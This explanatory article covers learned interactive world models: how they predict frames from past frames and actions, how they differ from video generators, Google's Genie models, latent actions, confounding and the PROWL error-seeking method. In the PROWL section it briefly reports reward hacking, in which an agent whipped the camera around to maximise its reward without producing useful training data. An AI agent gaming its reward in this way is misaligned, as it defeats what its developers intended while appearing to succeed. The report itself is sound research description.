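# Learned interactive world models: how they work, how they are tested, and what would show general capability

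## What is a learned interactive world model?

A learned interactive world model is a neural network that predicts what happens next in an environment from what has happened so far and what its users do. It learns the environment's behaviour from recordings, whereas an ordinary simulator follows rules that programmers wrote. Most current models produce video. A person presses keys or moves a mouse, and the network generates about twenty pictures a second that respond to this input. Researchers build these models as playable games and as environments for training and testing robots, driving systems and other software agents.

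In Minecraft, players dig up and place blocks in an open landscape. The game's engine, the program that runs it, keeps a list of which block stands where. When the player holds down the W key, the engine moves the player's coordinates forward, checks for a collision and draws the landscape from the new position. A learned world model can generate a scene that looks like Minecraft without a block list, coordinates or a collision check. Its network takes in the recent pictures and the information that W is down, and outputs a picture in which the trees are slightly closer. That picture goes to the screen and back into the network, as part of the input for the next picture.

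The startups Decart and Etched put a system like this online in late 2024 under the name Oasis. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) noticed that players who looked straight up at the sky or straight down at the ground found a new world when they looked back. This probably happened because a screen full of sky contains almost no information about the landscape below, and Oasis had no list of blocks from which to restore it. *ForgeWM* (2026) is a more recent example of Minecraft generated under keyboard and mouse control.

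### The core prediction

An observation is what one user or agent sees at one moment, usually a video frame. The world state is everything true of the environment at that moment, including a cave behind the player and the contents of a closed chest. An action is an input such as a key press, a mouse movement or a command to a robot arm. The dynamics are the rules by which the world state changes, on its own or in response to actions. For example, unsupported sand falls, and a block breaks if someone hits it long enough.

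Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, write the dynamics as

wₜ₊₁ ~ T( · | wₜ, aₜ)

Here wₜ is the world state at time t, and aₜ is the action (if there is one). The tilde means that the next state is drawn at random from a probability distribution T, which depends on the current state and action. A camera then turns each state into an observation that leaves out most of the state. Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish the true state from the model's internal state, which the model has to infer from past observations and actions and which generally differs from the true state.

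A world model that generates video skips the true state and predicts the next observation directly:

p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ)

This is the probability p of the next observation, oₜ₊₁, given (the vertical bar) every observation so far, o₁ to oₜ, and every action up to the one the user has just taken, a₁ to aₜ. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for side conditions such as a text prompt or a reference image.

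The formula gives a probability because the same past can lead to several futures. In Minecraft, for example, past video cannot determine where a creature will turn next or when the weather will change, so the model samples one plausible continuation. The formula conditions on the whole past because a single frame does not show how fast things are moving or what is behind the camera. In practice, a model can use only a limited stretch of past frames and actions, called its context window. The formula does not include the world state w, so the model must recover any information it needs about things out of view from earlier frames.

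A rollout is a run in which the model's own predictions become the input for its next predictions. Users play rollouts, which are harder for the model than its training task. Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026) explain why in *MIRA*, which presents a model of the car-football game Rocket League. In standard training, the model conditions on clean recorded frames, but in use it conditions on frames it generated, so small errors compound into drift. MIRA makes ten predictions per second, so five minutes of play is a chain of 3,000 predictions.

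The actions in the formula may come from a person or from a policy, which is the rule (usually another neural network) by which an agent chooses what to do. *GameWAM* (2026) distinguishes a control model, which chooses behaviour without explicitly modelling its visual consequences, from an interactive world model, which predicts those consequences but has no task of its own. When a policy and a world model are connected in a loop, the policy uses each observation to choose an action, and the world model uses that action to predict the next observation. *GameWAM* itself combines the two roles in one system that generates future frames and actions together.

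### Latents, attention, diffusion and autoregression

Nearly all the systems relevant here share some components. *Matrix-Game 4.0* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes the video model behind Skywork AI's system of the same name in enough detail to quantify these components.

A colour frame of 480 by 864 pixels consists of about 1.2 million numbers, most of which describe texture that has little to do with what happens next. An encoder network therefore compresses the video into latents, the model makes its predictions in that compressed form, and a decoder network turns the latents back into pixels. In Matrix-Game 4.0, one latent represents four consecutive frames, reducing about 5 million numbers to about 78,000, a factor of 64. According to Hu and colleagues, predicting latents makes the problem smaller, removes the need to generate unpredictable fine detail, and keeps long rollouts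 stable if the latent space is well organised. They add that predicting pixels directly remains competitive in some domains, notably where a policy depends on small visual details, and they consider the best choice an open question.

Attention relates parts of the video to one another. The network cuts each latent into patches (405 in Matrix-Game 4.0). For every patch, it computes how relevant each other patch is, then mixes in information from the others in proportion to their relevance. A patch at the edge of the screen, where half a tree is visible, can therefore use information from an earlier frame that showed the whole tree. In an interactive model, attention cannot use later frames because they do not exist yet. In Matrix-Game 4.0, attention covers the latest 20 latents, or 80 frames, plus a few stored reference frames.

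Diffusion is the method for producing each new latent. Training starts from a clean latent x out of a recording and an equally large array of random noise, ε, and mixes them:

z = (1 − σ)x + σε

The number σ sets the proportion of noise, from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the mixture z, the value of σ, and the past frames and actions, and must output ε − x, the direction from the clean latent x to the noise ε. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of that output. *Solaris* (Savva, Michel and colleagues, 2026) uses this variant, called flow matching, for its model of Minecraft. To generate, the model starts from pure noise and moves opposite to the predicted direction. If the prediction were perfect, one step would be enough, since ε − (ε − x) = x. Because it isn't, diffusion models normally take many small steps and correct the direction at each one.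 This is too slow for interactive systems, so they rely on distillation, which means training a faster model to reproduce the output of a slower one. Matrix-Game 4.0 uses one or two steps.

A diffusion transformer is a network that does this cleaning with layers of attention. Liu and colleagues find that most recent world models use one.

In autoregressive generation, each output becomes part of the next input. A few models use it without diffusion, producing a frame piece by piece, much as a language model produces words. More often, a system uses both, with diffusion making each frame or short group of frames and autoregression linking one group to the next. All of this computation has to fit in the time between two frames. The Decoder's *Generative AI startup Odyssey demos interactive AI-generated video* describes a 2025 system that produced a new frame every 40 milliseconds, or 25 per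 second.

### Three families of world model

Savva and colleagues trace the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who argued in 1943 that an organism with a small internal model of reality could try out its options mentally before acting. The term is still used broadly. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) applies it to any AI system that builds an internal model of an environment and uses it to predict what could happen there next. At least three distinct kinds of system fit this description.

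Some world models predict compact states so that an agent can plan or practise. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 model is the standard reference. They trained a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from step to step, to predict compact states, and then evolved a controller inside rollouts the network generated. The Dreamer models, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, continue this approach. Such models may reconstruct pictures during training, but, as Hu and colleagues observe, only to learn or inspect the compact state.

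Other models predict abstract features instead of images. The main example is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA model encodes its input into features and predicts the features of what comes next. Because it doesn't have to produce an image, it can ignore irrelevant detail, such as the exact flutter of leaves.

The models in the remaining family generate video of a world for a user. Savva and colleagues call these video world models, and they are the main subject here. Compact-state models and JEPA are covered later, with the agents that use them.

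The families overlap, and they differ mostly in what their output is for. MIRA predicts in a compact latent space, as the planning models do, and then decodes the result into pictures. The DIAMOND system of 2024 generated its worlds as full images and trained agents inside them. Other systems, such as World Labs' Marble, build an explicit three-dimensional scene for users to walk through. Hu and colleagues treat these systems separately because they get the geometry right without modelling how anything in the scene changes.

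### From 2024 to late 2026

By 2020, neural networks could generate the next game screen from controller input, but the current wave of research began in 2024. Hu and colleagues describe its main systems. Genie 1, from Google DeepMind, learned to generate controllable worlds from video with no record of the actions taken. GameNGen simulated the shooter DOOM in real time from past frames and player actions. DIAMOND ran as a playable engine for Atari games and the shooter Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, and Oasis did the same for Minecraft.

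Two years later, a few companies offer models meant for almost any scene, while research groups work on models of single games. Google opened Genie 4, its newest Genie model, to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan on 18 November 2026 (*Genie 4 is now available*) and to developers a day later (*Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026). Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) presents a research preview that users steer with camera movements and typed actions. Among the single-game models, *Towards Data-Efficient, Real-Time World Models* (2026) introduces WHAM-RT, which runs more than 79 times faster than its predecessor WHAM and achieves comparable quality after training on 28 hours of recorded play instead of about a year. Solaris, MIRA, and the startup Odyssey's Agora-1 (Oliver Cameron, *Agora-1*, 2026) each give several players their own views of one world.

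| System | Maker | Users with their own view | Frames per second | Trained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 4 | Google DeepMind | 1 | 24 | Not stated |
| GWM Worlds 2 | Runway | 1 | 24 | A general audio-video generator, fine-tuned on scenes annotated with timed events |
| WHAM-RT | Authors of *Towards Data-Efficient, Real-Time World Models* | 1 | 17 | As little as 28 hours of play in one game |
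| Solaris | New York University | 2 | 20 in the recordings; generation speed not stated | 12.64 million frames of Minecraft, played by scripted bots |
| Agora-1 | Odyssey | Up to 4 | Real time; no figure stated | Internal game state of the shooter GoldenEye |
| MIRA | General Intuition, Kyutai and Epic Games | 4 | 20 | 10,000 hours of Rocket League, played by bots |

The frame rates are not directly comparable because Genie 4 and GWM Worlds 2 produce 720p video from their makers' servers, while MIRA generates four views at once on a single Nvidia B200 chip.

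### What "from data alone" means

Developers often say that learned interactive world models learn a world from data alone. Cameron calls Agora-1 a learned game engine and says that neither the part that updates the game nor the part that draws it relies on hard-coded gameplay logic or rendering rules. This claim is about the running system, and means that no hand-written rule decides what happens while people play.

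Matrix-Game 4.0 does not count as a learned interactive world model, because its dynamics are coded rather than learned. A conventional engine tracks health, inventory, gravity and collisions and renders a crude picture made of plain blocks, and a video model paints detail over it. If a player shoots at an oil barrel, the engine determines whether the shot hits, and the video model draws the explosion. Zhang and colleagues chose this split because they doubt that video models can yet maintain a world's state and rules by themselves. The system produces 60 frames per second on one consumer graphics card.

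The phrase can still apply when an engine produced the recordings. To make the Solaris data, Savva and colleagues ran real Minecraft servers with pairs of scripted bots, and matched each bot with a second one that ran the official game to record the view. They collected about 88 hours per player. Rocket League generated every frame that MIRA learned from. Agora-1 relied even more on its source game, because it trained on the game's internal records, such as each player's health and position. Programmers' rules shaped all of this data, but the models received examples of those rules rather than the code.

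When an engine generates the training data, researchers can run the same actions through it to see what should have happened. But a model learns only from the situations that the bots got into, and has to extrapolate to the rest. Savva and colleagues scripted their bots because bots acting at random produce footage too simple and chaotic to learn from, while bots trained to win rewards tend to produce footage with little variety. This approach also requires an existing engine, so a model could learn to copy Minecraft only after someone had written the game. Models of places that have no engine, such as a kitchen or a busy street, would be more valuable. Video of those places is plentiful, but as Wu and colleagues point out, it often comes with no record of the actions behind it.

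## How does it differ from a video generator?

A video generator, such as Google's Veo, makes a clip from a prompt and takes no further input while the clip plays. Video generators learn from footage that has no record of actions. They can produce a convincing kitchen or busy street, and many use the same diffusion transformers as learned interactive world models. The two kinds of model differ mainly in what information they can use and how much time they have to make each frame.

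### Order, actions and time

A typical video generator makes all the frames of a clip together, starting from noise and removing it over many steps. At each step, attention relates every frame to every other, including later ones. If the clip ends with a vase in pieces on the floor, the network can adjust the earlier frames so that the vase is already sliding towards the edge of the table. *Vid2World* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) identifies this two-way influence as one of two barriers to using a video generator as a world model. A world model can't draw on later frames because they depend on future actions. It has to finish and show each frame, or short group of frames, before the next action arrives, and it can't revise them afterwards.

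In the notation used above, a video generator draws a whole clip of n frames at once from

p(o₁, …, oₙ | c)

where c is the prompt. A world model draws one observation at a time, given the past observations and actions. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, consider this generally the harder technical problem, because inaccuracies accumulate from frame to frame.

The other barrier Huang and colleagues identify is the lack of action conditioning. A video generator usually takes one prompt for the whole clip, and any plausible future that fits the prompt is acceptable. A world model must produce a suitable future for each action the user might take. Developers can't prepare these futures in advance, because even with only four possible inputs per frame and 24 frames per second, one second of play allows 4²⁴ input sequences, or about 281 trillion.

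A video generator can also take minutes to make a clip, because nobody is controlling it as it runs. A world model running at 24 frames per second has about 42 milliseconds per frame. But a high frame rate doesn't guarantee a quick response. *Advancing Open-source World Models* (Robbyant Team, 2026) reports that LingBot-World produces 16 frames per second with a delay of under one second, so up to 16 frames may pass between a key press and its effect. Models that generate frames in groups are prone to such delays, because a key press that comes just after a group has started can't affect the picture until the next group.

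### One room, two sets of key presses

Suppose the first frame shows a living room with a blue door straight ahead, the end of a sofa at the left edge and part of a window at the right edge. A cat is walking across the rug. Anna turns left for one second. Ben starts from the same frame, turns right for one second and then left for one second, so he faces the door again.

For Anna, everything in the picture must slide to the right until the door disappears and the rest of the sofa comes into view. The first frame doesn't show how long the sofa is, so the model can generate any reasonable length, but must keep it the same afterwards. For Ben, the picture must slide to the left to show the window, then slide back to the same blue door in the same position. The cat should have moved, because two seconds have passed.

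A video generator given the first frame and the prompt "the camera looks around the living room" could produce either sequence, or a third in which the camera tilts up to the ceiling. All three would satisfy the prompt.

A clip can look beautiful and still not match Ben's key presses or what he saw earlier. The camera might turn left when he presses right, or start turning before he presses anything. The door might have turned green when he returns, or the cat might jump back to where it started because the model has copied the first frame. A viewer without a record of Ben's key presses could not detect the first two errors, so ratings of picture quality alone would miss them.

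Ben's return to the door is also harder to generate for a world model than for a video generator. A generator that makes a clip of the whole movement works on the first and last views of the door together, so it can adjust them to match. A world model generates the window before Ben has decided whether to turn back. If he does, it has to recover the door from earlier frames.

TechRadar's *Google Genie 3 lets you create 3D worlds, explore them* describes a demonstration in which stripes of blue paint were still in the right places on a wall after the view had turned away and back. This shows that Genie 3 can preserve changes while they are out of view, but not how often it does. Users can test this themselves in sample worlds from Google Labs, including one where a rolling blue orb leaves a trail of paint and another where a walker leaves footprints in snow.

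### Static 3D scenes and game engines

Other methods guarantee that the door stays blue. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a network that gives the colour and density of every point in a scene. Gaussian splatting represents the scene as a large number of small, soft-edged coloured blobs. Software can draw either kind of scene from any camera position, and Ben will find the same door after an hour. In a static scene like this, however, the cat stays frozen in mid-step. Parker-Holder and Fruchter point out that these methods depend on an explicit 3D representation and Genie 3 does not. They call Genie 3's consistency emergent, meaning that it arose from training. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) also contrasts a world that the model generates as the user moves with a static 3D snapshot.

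A hand-written game engine can handle both the door and the cat because it keeps a record of each. But programmers have to write the rules for how the cat moves, and artists have to build the room. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, Shlomi Fruchter, who co-leads the Genie work, says that Genie uses no game engine to simulate spilled water, rain or a ball that someone bumps into.

PC Gamer's *Google DeepMind's new AI is nearly here* objects that ordinary games have kept track of more than one minute of play for decades, and probably at lower cost. The objection is strong if the user wants to play an existing game, but weaker if they want a new place from a one-sentence description, which no engine provides without further work. Developers can also make an engine repeat a situation exactly, which is useful for testing agents. Google's *Get started with Project Genie* warns that regenerating a world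 from the same prompts can give different results.

### Google's Genie models

Google DeepMind develops both video generators and world models. When it announced the world model Genie 3 in August 2025, its video generator Veo 3 had an 8-second limit, according to TechRadar. PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google’s Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025) reports that the previous world model, Genie 2, had a maximum resolution of 360p and allowed a small set of actions for about 10 to 20 seconds. Genie 3 generated 720p video at 24 frames per second and was the first in the series to respond in real time.

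Genie 3 also introduced typed instructions that change a world while it runs, such as by altering the weather or adding a character. Parker-Holder and Fruchter caution that the agent in the world doesn't necessarily make these changes itself, and that it can directly perform only a limited range of actions. For instance, a user might be able to add a boat by typing but not be able to build one through the agent's actions.

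Genie 3 was initially available only to a small group of academics and creators. On 29 January 2026, Google opened it to US subscribers of its AI Ultra plan through a web app called Project Genie. Each session lasted at most 60 seconds, and the app did not yet include the typed changes. Google's help page lists several known faults: the controls respond late, characters sometimes run backwards or can't be controlled, and the picture occasionally gets darker over time. The darkening resembles the drift described earlier. A video generator can't have the control faults, because its viewers have no controls.

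Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026 as a preview for selected testers, and it has since reached AI Ultra subscribers. The model generates its own sound, including music, background noise and the speech of characters who talk with the user. Users can change the world by typing as they explore. Google DeepMind says its Gemini Omni model helps make the worlds look and behave realistically.

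Genie 4 can also be directed by a language model. Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026) describes how Gemini 3.8 Flash monitors the scene, divides a goal into steps, checks the generated images to see whether each step has succeeded, and changes the plan if the user intervenes. In a robotics experiment, the more powerful Gemini 4 Argon divided a task into steps and passed them as text to Genie 4, which generated video of Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo playing checkers.

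Because of this division of labour, the language model may be largely responsible when events in a demonstration happen in a sensible order. The video is therefore weaker evidence that Genie 4 has itself learned how one event causes another. Google DeepMind expects to go further in this direction. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* quotes the company's view that hybrid world models, which combine the structured reasoning of code and language models with pixel-level simulation, are a promising path.

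Google DeepMind reports that objects and visual details in the model's worlds can change as a session gets longer, after several complex edits, or when the user moves around. Interactions between several users or independent agents are still a research problem. The model does not reproduce real places with full accuracy, and text is often legible only if it was part of the initial description. Google adds that the camera responds with a delay and that intricate physical interactions remain difficult.

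Google still sees separate uses for its video models. Diego Rivas of Google DeepMind said real-time generation matters most when filmmakers are trying out ideas and making storyboards, according to Punto Informatico's *Genie 4 di Google porta suoni e fotorealismo nelle simulazioni*. Gemini Omni, which can generate video from images, audio and text, might later turn these prototypes into finished footage, but Rivas said this was a long way off.

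### How long does a Genie world last?

Published figures for Genie 3 and Genie 4 range from one minute to several minutes. They are hard to compare because they measure different things.

| Model | Duration | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | Several minutes | How long a world stays largely consistent | Parker-Holder and Fruchter |
| Genie 3 | Up to 1 minute | How far back the model's visual memory goes | Parker-Holder and Fruchter |
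| Genie 3 in Project Genie | 60 seconds at first, 3 minutes since November 2026 | Longest session the app allows | Google |
| Genie 4 | Up to 2 minutes | How long a scene stays consistent | The Indian Express |
| Genie 4, during the preview | A few minutes | Continuous interaction the model can support | Google DeepMind |
| Genie 4, after the release to subscribers | About 1 minute | Continuous interaction at present | Mynavi News |

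A world can stay consistent for longer than the model's memory lasts. If a user walks steadily down a street for three minutes, the model only has to make each new stretch fit the last one, but if the user then turns round and walks back, it also has to reproduce houses it generated minutes earlier.

The Indian Express describes Genie 4's two minutes as double its predecessor's limit. That fits Genie 3's one-minute memory but not the several minutes of consistency that Parker-Holder and Fruchter reported, so the two-minute figure may also refer to memory.

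The two figures for continuous interaction with Genie 4 conflict. Mynavi News took the one-minute figure from the official model page at the time of the subscriber release, so that figure is probably more accurate for subscribers. Genie 4 has better pictures and sound than Genie 3, but its sessions are shorter, and Google recommends Genie 3 for longer runs.

### Turning a video generator into a world model

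Many recent world models start out as video generators. Huang and colleagues explain that a generator can learn from ordinary video how things look and move. Developers then need only a smaller set of recordings with actions, which are expensive to collect, to make the generator interactive. The conversion has four parts.

1. **Restrict the network to the past.** Developers block attention from each frame to later frames, which requires no change to the network's learned weights. Some generators also contain convolution layers, which blend each frame with its neighbours on both sides using fixed weights. Huang and colleagues shift the weights for future frames onto past ones, on the assumption that recent changes will continue in a straight line.
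2. **Add an action input.** The network receives the user's action for each frame, in addition to any prompt for the whole scene.
3. **Fine-tune on recordings with actions.** The training task changes too. A standard generator learns from clips in which every frame is equally noisy, but a world model has to clean a noisy new frame with clean past frames as context. Huang and colleagues therefore give each frame its own random noise level during training, so that the network learns to handle unequal amounts of noise.
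4. **Speed it up.** Distillation reduces the number of cleaning steps.

Huang and colleagues converted a video generator with 1.4 billion parameters (learned weights) into world models for robot manipulation, a 3D game and outdoor navigation. They report better results than earlier conversion methods and existing world models.

Developers can also add action controls before they restrict the network to past frames. *Causal Forcing++* (2026) describes a small example in which researchers labelled footage with camera positions, fine-tuned the open video generator Wan2.1-1.3B to follow these positions, and then distilled it into a model that generates frames in order. The user controls only the camera, and the researchers left a fully real-time version for future work. The Robbyant Team used a similar order for LingBot-World, which they also trained to stay consistent over longer periods before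 speeding it up.

The conversion can damage what the generator has already learned. *Mix Forcing* (2026) attributes this to a change in what each frame can draw on, from the whole clip in the original training to only the past in the new training. To address this, it mixes both kinds of attention during the conversion.

### Is the distinction disappearing?

There is a good case that the distinction between video generators and world models is blurring. On this view, developers can add interactivity to any sufficiently good video model. Many world models start with a video generator's weights, which provide much of what they have learned about light, materials and movement. Genie 4 draws on Gemini Omni. Fruchter expects the technology to lead to a new medium between watching a film and playing a game.

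Ordinary video contains no key presses, so training on it cannot teach a network which key turns the camera left. Converting a video generator into a world model adds data in which actions are correlated with their results. For LingBot-World, the Robbyant Team also wrote some captions without mentioning camera movement, to separate the description of a scene from the control of motion. LingBot-World still learns from correlations, so the team overstates the contrast when it calls video generators "dreamers" rather than "simulators" on the grounds that they reproduce statistical correlations without a grounded understanding of cause and effect.

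The two kinds of model may therefore have nearly the same network and still need different tests. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* argues that a model can show a ball rolling down a hill convincingly without having learned any physics, and that physics is harder to fake when a user does something unexpected. Likewise, in the living room, a perfect clip of a left turn is no evidence that the model will turn right when Ben presses the key, or that the blue door will be there when he turns back.

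## How does a model learn what an action does?

To learn that pressing a key turns the view right, a model needs training data that connects actions to their results. Developers can log the inputs as someone plays, use a second model to estimate them afterwards, or train the network to derive its own set of actions from video.

### Logged and guessed actions

Logs are the most reliable source. For MIRA, Hu and colleagues recorded what each bot intended, which keys their software pressed, and which action the game carried out. The model trains on the key presses, and the other two records serve as checks. Robot logs contain finer commands than key presses. The robot-arm simulator in *BWM* (2026) uses the commanded position and angle of the end of the arm at every step. But only someone with access to the game or robot can make such logs.

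When video has no recorded actions, an inverse dynamics model can infer each action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than predicting the future because the result is already visible. If the whole scene slides to the left, for example, the player probably turned right. Developers can train the labelling model on a small set of video with logged actions, then run it on a much larger collection without them. VPT (2022) used this method on internet video to train a policy, and the same kind of labels can train a world model. The method can't recover an action that had no visible effect, such as walking into a wall. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) also object in *Genie* that the logged actions are costly to collect and may not generalise to other environments.

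### Genie 1's latent actions

Bruce and colleagues trained Genie 1 without action labels, using 30,000 hours of internet video of two-dimensional platform games, in which a character seen from the side runs and jumps. One part of the system, the latent action model, learned a set of actions from this video.

1. An encoder receives all the frames so far and the next frame. It outputs a short list of numbers describing the change.
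2. The model replaces this list with the closest of eight stored lists, which together form the codebook.
3. A decoder receives the earlier frames and the chosen codebook entry, but not the next frame, which it has to rebuild.
4. Training adjusts the encoder, codebook and decoder to reduce the error in the rebuilt frame.

A choice among eight entries carries only three bits of information, while each colour frame of 160 by 90 pixels has 43,200 numbers, so the code cannot hold a copy of the frame. The code is most useful if it specifies what the earlier frames don't determine, which in a platform game is mainly whether the character moves left, moves right or jumps.

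A much larger network then learns to generate the game with these codes as its actions. During play, only the codebook from the latent action model is still used, and the player picks a number from 0 to 7. Players have to try each number to learn what it does, as with an unfamiliar controller, but Bruce and colleagues found that the numbers' effects stayed consistent from scene to scene.

A few labelled actions are enough to connect the codes to real controls. Bruce and colleagues used the latent action model to label expert play in CoinRun, a platform game the model had almost certainly never seen, and trained a policy to choose the same codes. This policy did as well as one trained entirely on real actions, with as few as 200 expert samples used to translate its codes into real actions.

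### Latent actions since 2025

Eight codes are too few to represent the actions in ordinary video, such as people dancing, cars driving past and hands playing guitars. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained models on a large collection of YouTube videos and compared codebooks with continuous codes of 128 numbers. They limited the information in the continuous codes by adding noise or by pushing most of the numbers towards zero. In a video of a man walking into a room, the continuous codes captured his entrance, while the codebook version produced something closer to a blob.

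A looser code can also contain information about things other than actions, such as leaves moving in the wind or, at worst, the entire next frame. To test whether the code was copying the next frame, Garrido and colleagues spliced unrelated videos together. If it were, the prediction error would not rise at the cut, but the error at least doubled in every model they tested.

The latent actions were tied to places in the picture because the people and objects in these videos don't share a common type of body. A latent action taken from a man walking left made a flying ball move left. In a video of two people, a similar latent action moved only the person closest to where the walker had been. Garrido and colleagues then trained a small controller to translate robot commands into latent actions. The controller needed information about the scene as well as the command, because the same arm movement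 looks different from another camera position. With this controller, the model planned arm movements about as well as a comparable model trained on real actions, although more specialised models did better.

*OneLA* (2026) uses one set of latent actions for games, navigation, driving and robots, with small networks that translate each system's own controls into this set. It points out that a latent action describes a motion that took place, whereas a key press is a command whose effect depends on the scene. Pressing "forward" may produce no motion if an obstacle blocks the path.

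Latent actions can also mix the agent's behaviour with its surroundings. *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces this to representations that combine the agent's physical state with background and appearance. Its method learns a compact description of the agent to separate them. Some of the newest methods extract latent actions from a pretrained video generator. *DreamX* (2026) reads them from the generator's internal representation. *World Models as Native Latent Action Models* (2026) trains on pairs that differ only in motion, so that appearance can't account for the difference.

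### How the action enters the network

The simplest method, used in Genie 1, is to turn each action code into a list of numbers and add it to the numbers that represent its frame. Bruce and colleagues found that this gave better control than the common method of attaching the action as extra data. In MIRA, the actions rescale and shift the network's internal values in every layer, equally across the whole picture. These methods suit a small, fixed set of buttons, but the network has to learn which parts of the picture each button affects.

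With cross-attention, image patches take information from a separate list of actions, as they do from a text prompt in many video generators. This suits detailed commands with precise timing. *BWM* gives every robot command its own entry in the list, which preserves the timing even though one latent covers several frames. It also sends a summary of the commands, matched to the timing of the latents, by a route like MIRA's.

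A camera path gives the position and direction of the camera for each frame. It suits worlds that people only look around in, and researchers can label existing footage with camera positions, as they did in the Wan2.1 conversion described earlier. But a camera path can't represent actions such as opening a door or picking up a cup.

### Seeing an action and choosing it

A model can learn the wrong effect for an action even from perfect logs. Suppose a model learns to drive from recordings made in thick fog by drivers who know the road. The camera shows only fog at 1,000 moments, and a wall is just ahead at 100 of them. The drivers know where the walls are and usually brake for them.

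| | Wall ahead | No wall | Share with a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Driver does not brake | 10 | 855 | 1% |
| All moments | 100 | 900 | 10% |

In the recordings, braking is good evidence of a wall. But a user who brakes on a whim doesn't put a wall on the road, so a wall should still appear 10% of the time. In the notation of causal inference, p(wall | brake) is 0.67, while p(wall | do(brake)) is 0.10, where "do" means that someone set the action independently of the situation. A model trained to match the recordings learns the 0.67. In its simulated world, braking makes walls more likely to appear, so a policy trained there would learn not to brake. More recordings of the same drivers would only bring the model's estimate closer to 0.67.

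This problem is called confounding. It arises when whoever chose the action knew something that the model's input leaves out. If the wall were visible in the frames, the model could predict it from the picture and would not need to infer it from the brake. MIRA's training data meets this condition, because the bots that played Rocket League read the game's exact internal state, while the model receives only pictures and key presses. Latent actions are also vulnerable to confounding. *Olaf-World* (2026) notes that they are sensitive to distractors correlated with actions.

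One remedy is to choose actions at random. If a coin toss decided when to brake, the driver would brake in about 50 of the 100 moments with a wall and 450 of the 900 without one. A wall would then be present in about 10% of moments, whether or not the driver braked. Savov, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments*, propose training a model like Genie on data from a random agent, mainly because this is cheaper than collecting demonstrations. But a random driver rarely gets far down the road before crashing, and Savva and colleagues, as noted earlier, rejected random play for Solaris.

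Recording many different policies is a compromise. Drivers who don't know the road would brake at different moments, which weakens the link between braking and walls. Variety also helps with a related fault in MIRA. Its bots open almost every match by boosting towards the ball, so the model can predict the boost from the kickoff alone. As a result, it sometimes generates a boost when the player has pressed nothing. In about 40 minutes of human play, Hu and colleagues counted roughly 80 boosts and 30 jumps that nobody had commanded.

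Counterfactual tests can reveal these errors but don't correct them. A tester starts the model many times from the same foggy frame, brakes in half of the runs, and counts the walls that appear in each half. Any consistent difference between the two halves is an error. Hu and colleagues ran a related test. They applied the actions from one recording to the opening frame of another and asked people how faithfully the resulting clips followed those actions.

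### Pictures first, actions later

MIRA's frames looked plausible early in training, and most of the remaining training refined how actions affect them. This is probably because most of a frame can be predicted from the previous frames, whatever the player presses, so a model can remove most of its error before it has learned much about the controls.

Hu and colleagues also found that the model rendered common actions almost perfectly but was worse at rare ones, such as reversing or rolling in the air. When they trained on more distinct recordings with the same amount of computation, image quality stopped improving beyond about 50 hours of play, but the response to controls kept improving. Developers who judge progress by appearance could therefore stop collecting data too soon.

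### PROWL: searching for the model's mistakes

Even large recordings of ordinary play contain few examples of rare actions. Odyssey's *PROWL* (Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) searches for them by rewarding an agent for finding situations where the world model makes mistakes. The world model is the video generator Wan2.1-1.3B, trained further on recordings of people looking for caves in Minecraft. It receives actions as short phrases, such as "forward x3", through the generator's cross-attention to text.

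An agent then plays the real game. The world model receives the beginning of each stretch of play and the agent's actions, and predicts the rest. Software compares the prediction with what the game showed, measuring the error in both the latents and how each pixel moves. The agent's reward rises with the model's error.

The hardest stretches go into a store that holds 256. At regular intervals, the world model trains on an equal mix of these and the original human recordings. The software then scores the stored stretches again and lowers the priority of those the model now predicts well. This training changes only the 280 million parameters that connect actions to the picture, to protect what the model has learned about appearance.

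Large errors are not always useful for training. The agent starts as a copy of a VPT policy, and a penalty discourages it from straying too far from the original. When Güzel and colleagues made the penalty too weak, the agent swung the camera around at about twice the speed of the other agents. This earned high rewards but taught the model little of use. They call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent maximised its reward without doing what they wanted.

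For comparison, they gave another copy of the model the same amount of extra training, but on play by the unchanged VPT policy. They tested all versions on human play in three other Minecraft tasks, such as building a waterfall. The table shows the error in pixel motion (lower is better).

| Test clips | Before extra training | Extra training on VPT play | PROWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 28.16 | 25.61 | 24.60 |
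| Hardest 75 | 32.39 | 27.87 | 26.07 |
| Hardest 30 | 37.14 | 31.56 | 29.38 |

PROWL reduced the error by 13% across all clips, but about 70% of that reduction came from the extra training on VPT play. The search itself lowered the error by a further 4%, or 7% on the hardest 30 clips.

The difference was larger for unusual actions. The agents found 27 combinations of actions that appeared in neither the human recordings nor the VPT play, and on these PROWL's motion error was 9.1% lower than the comparison model's. PROWL's own agents supplied these test cases, so the comparison favours it. *Introducing PROWL-1* (Hawke, 2026) gives the example of a 180-degree turn followed by a dash, where the original model's picture collapsed halfway through the turn.

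Güzel and colleagues ran each version only once, so chance could explain part of the smaller differences, and they tested only in Minecraft. PROWL also needs the real game during training to show what should have happened. Hawke suggests that physics simulators and tests with real robots could serve the same purpose in other settings.

### How far does "data alone" hold?

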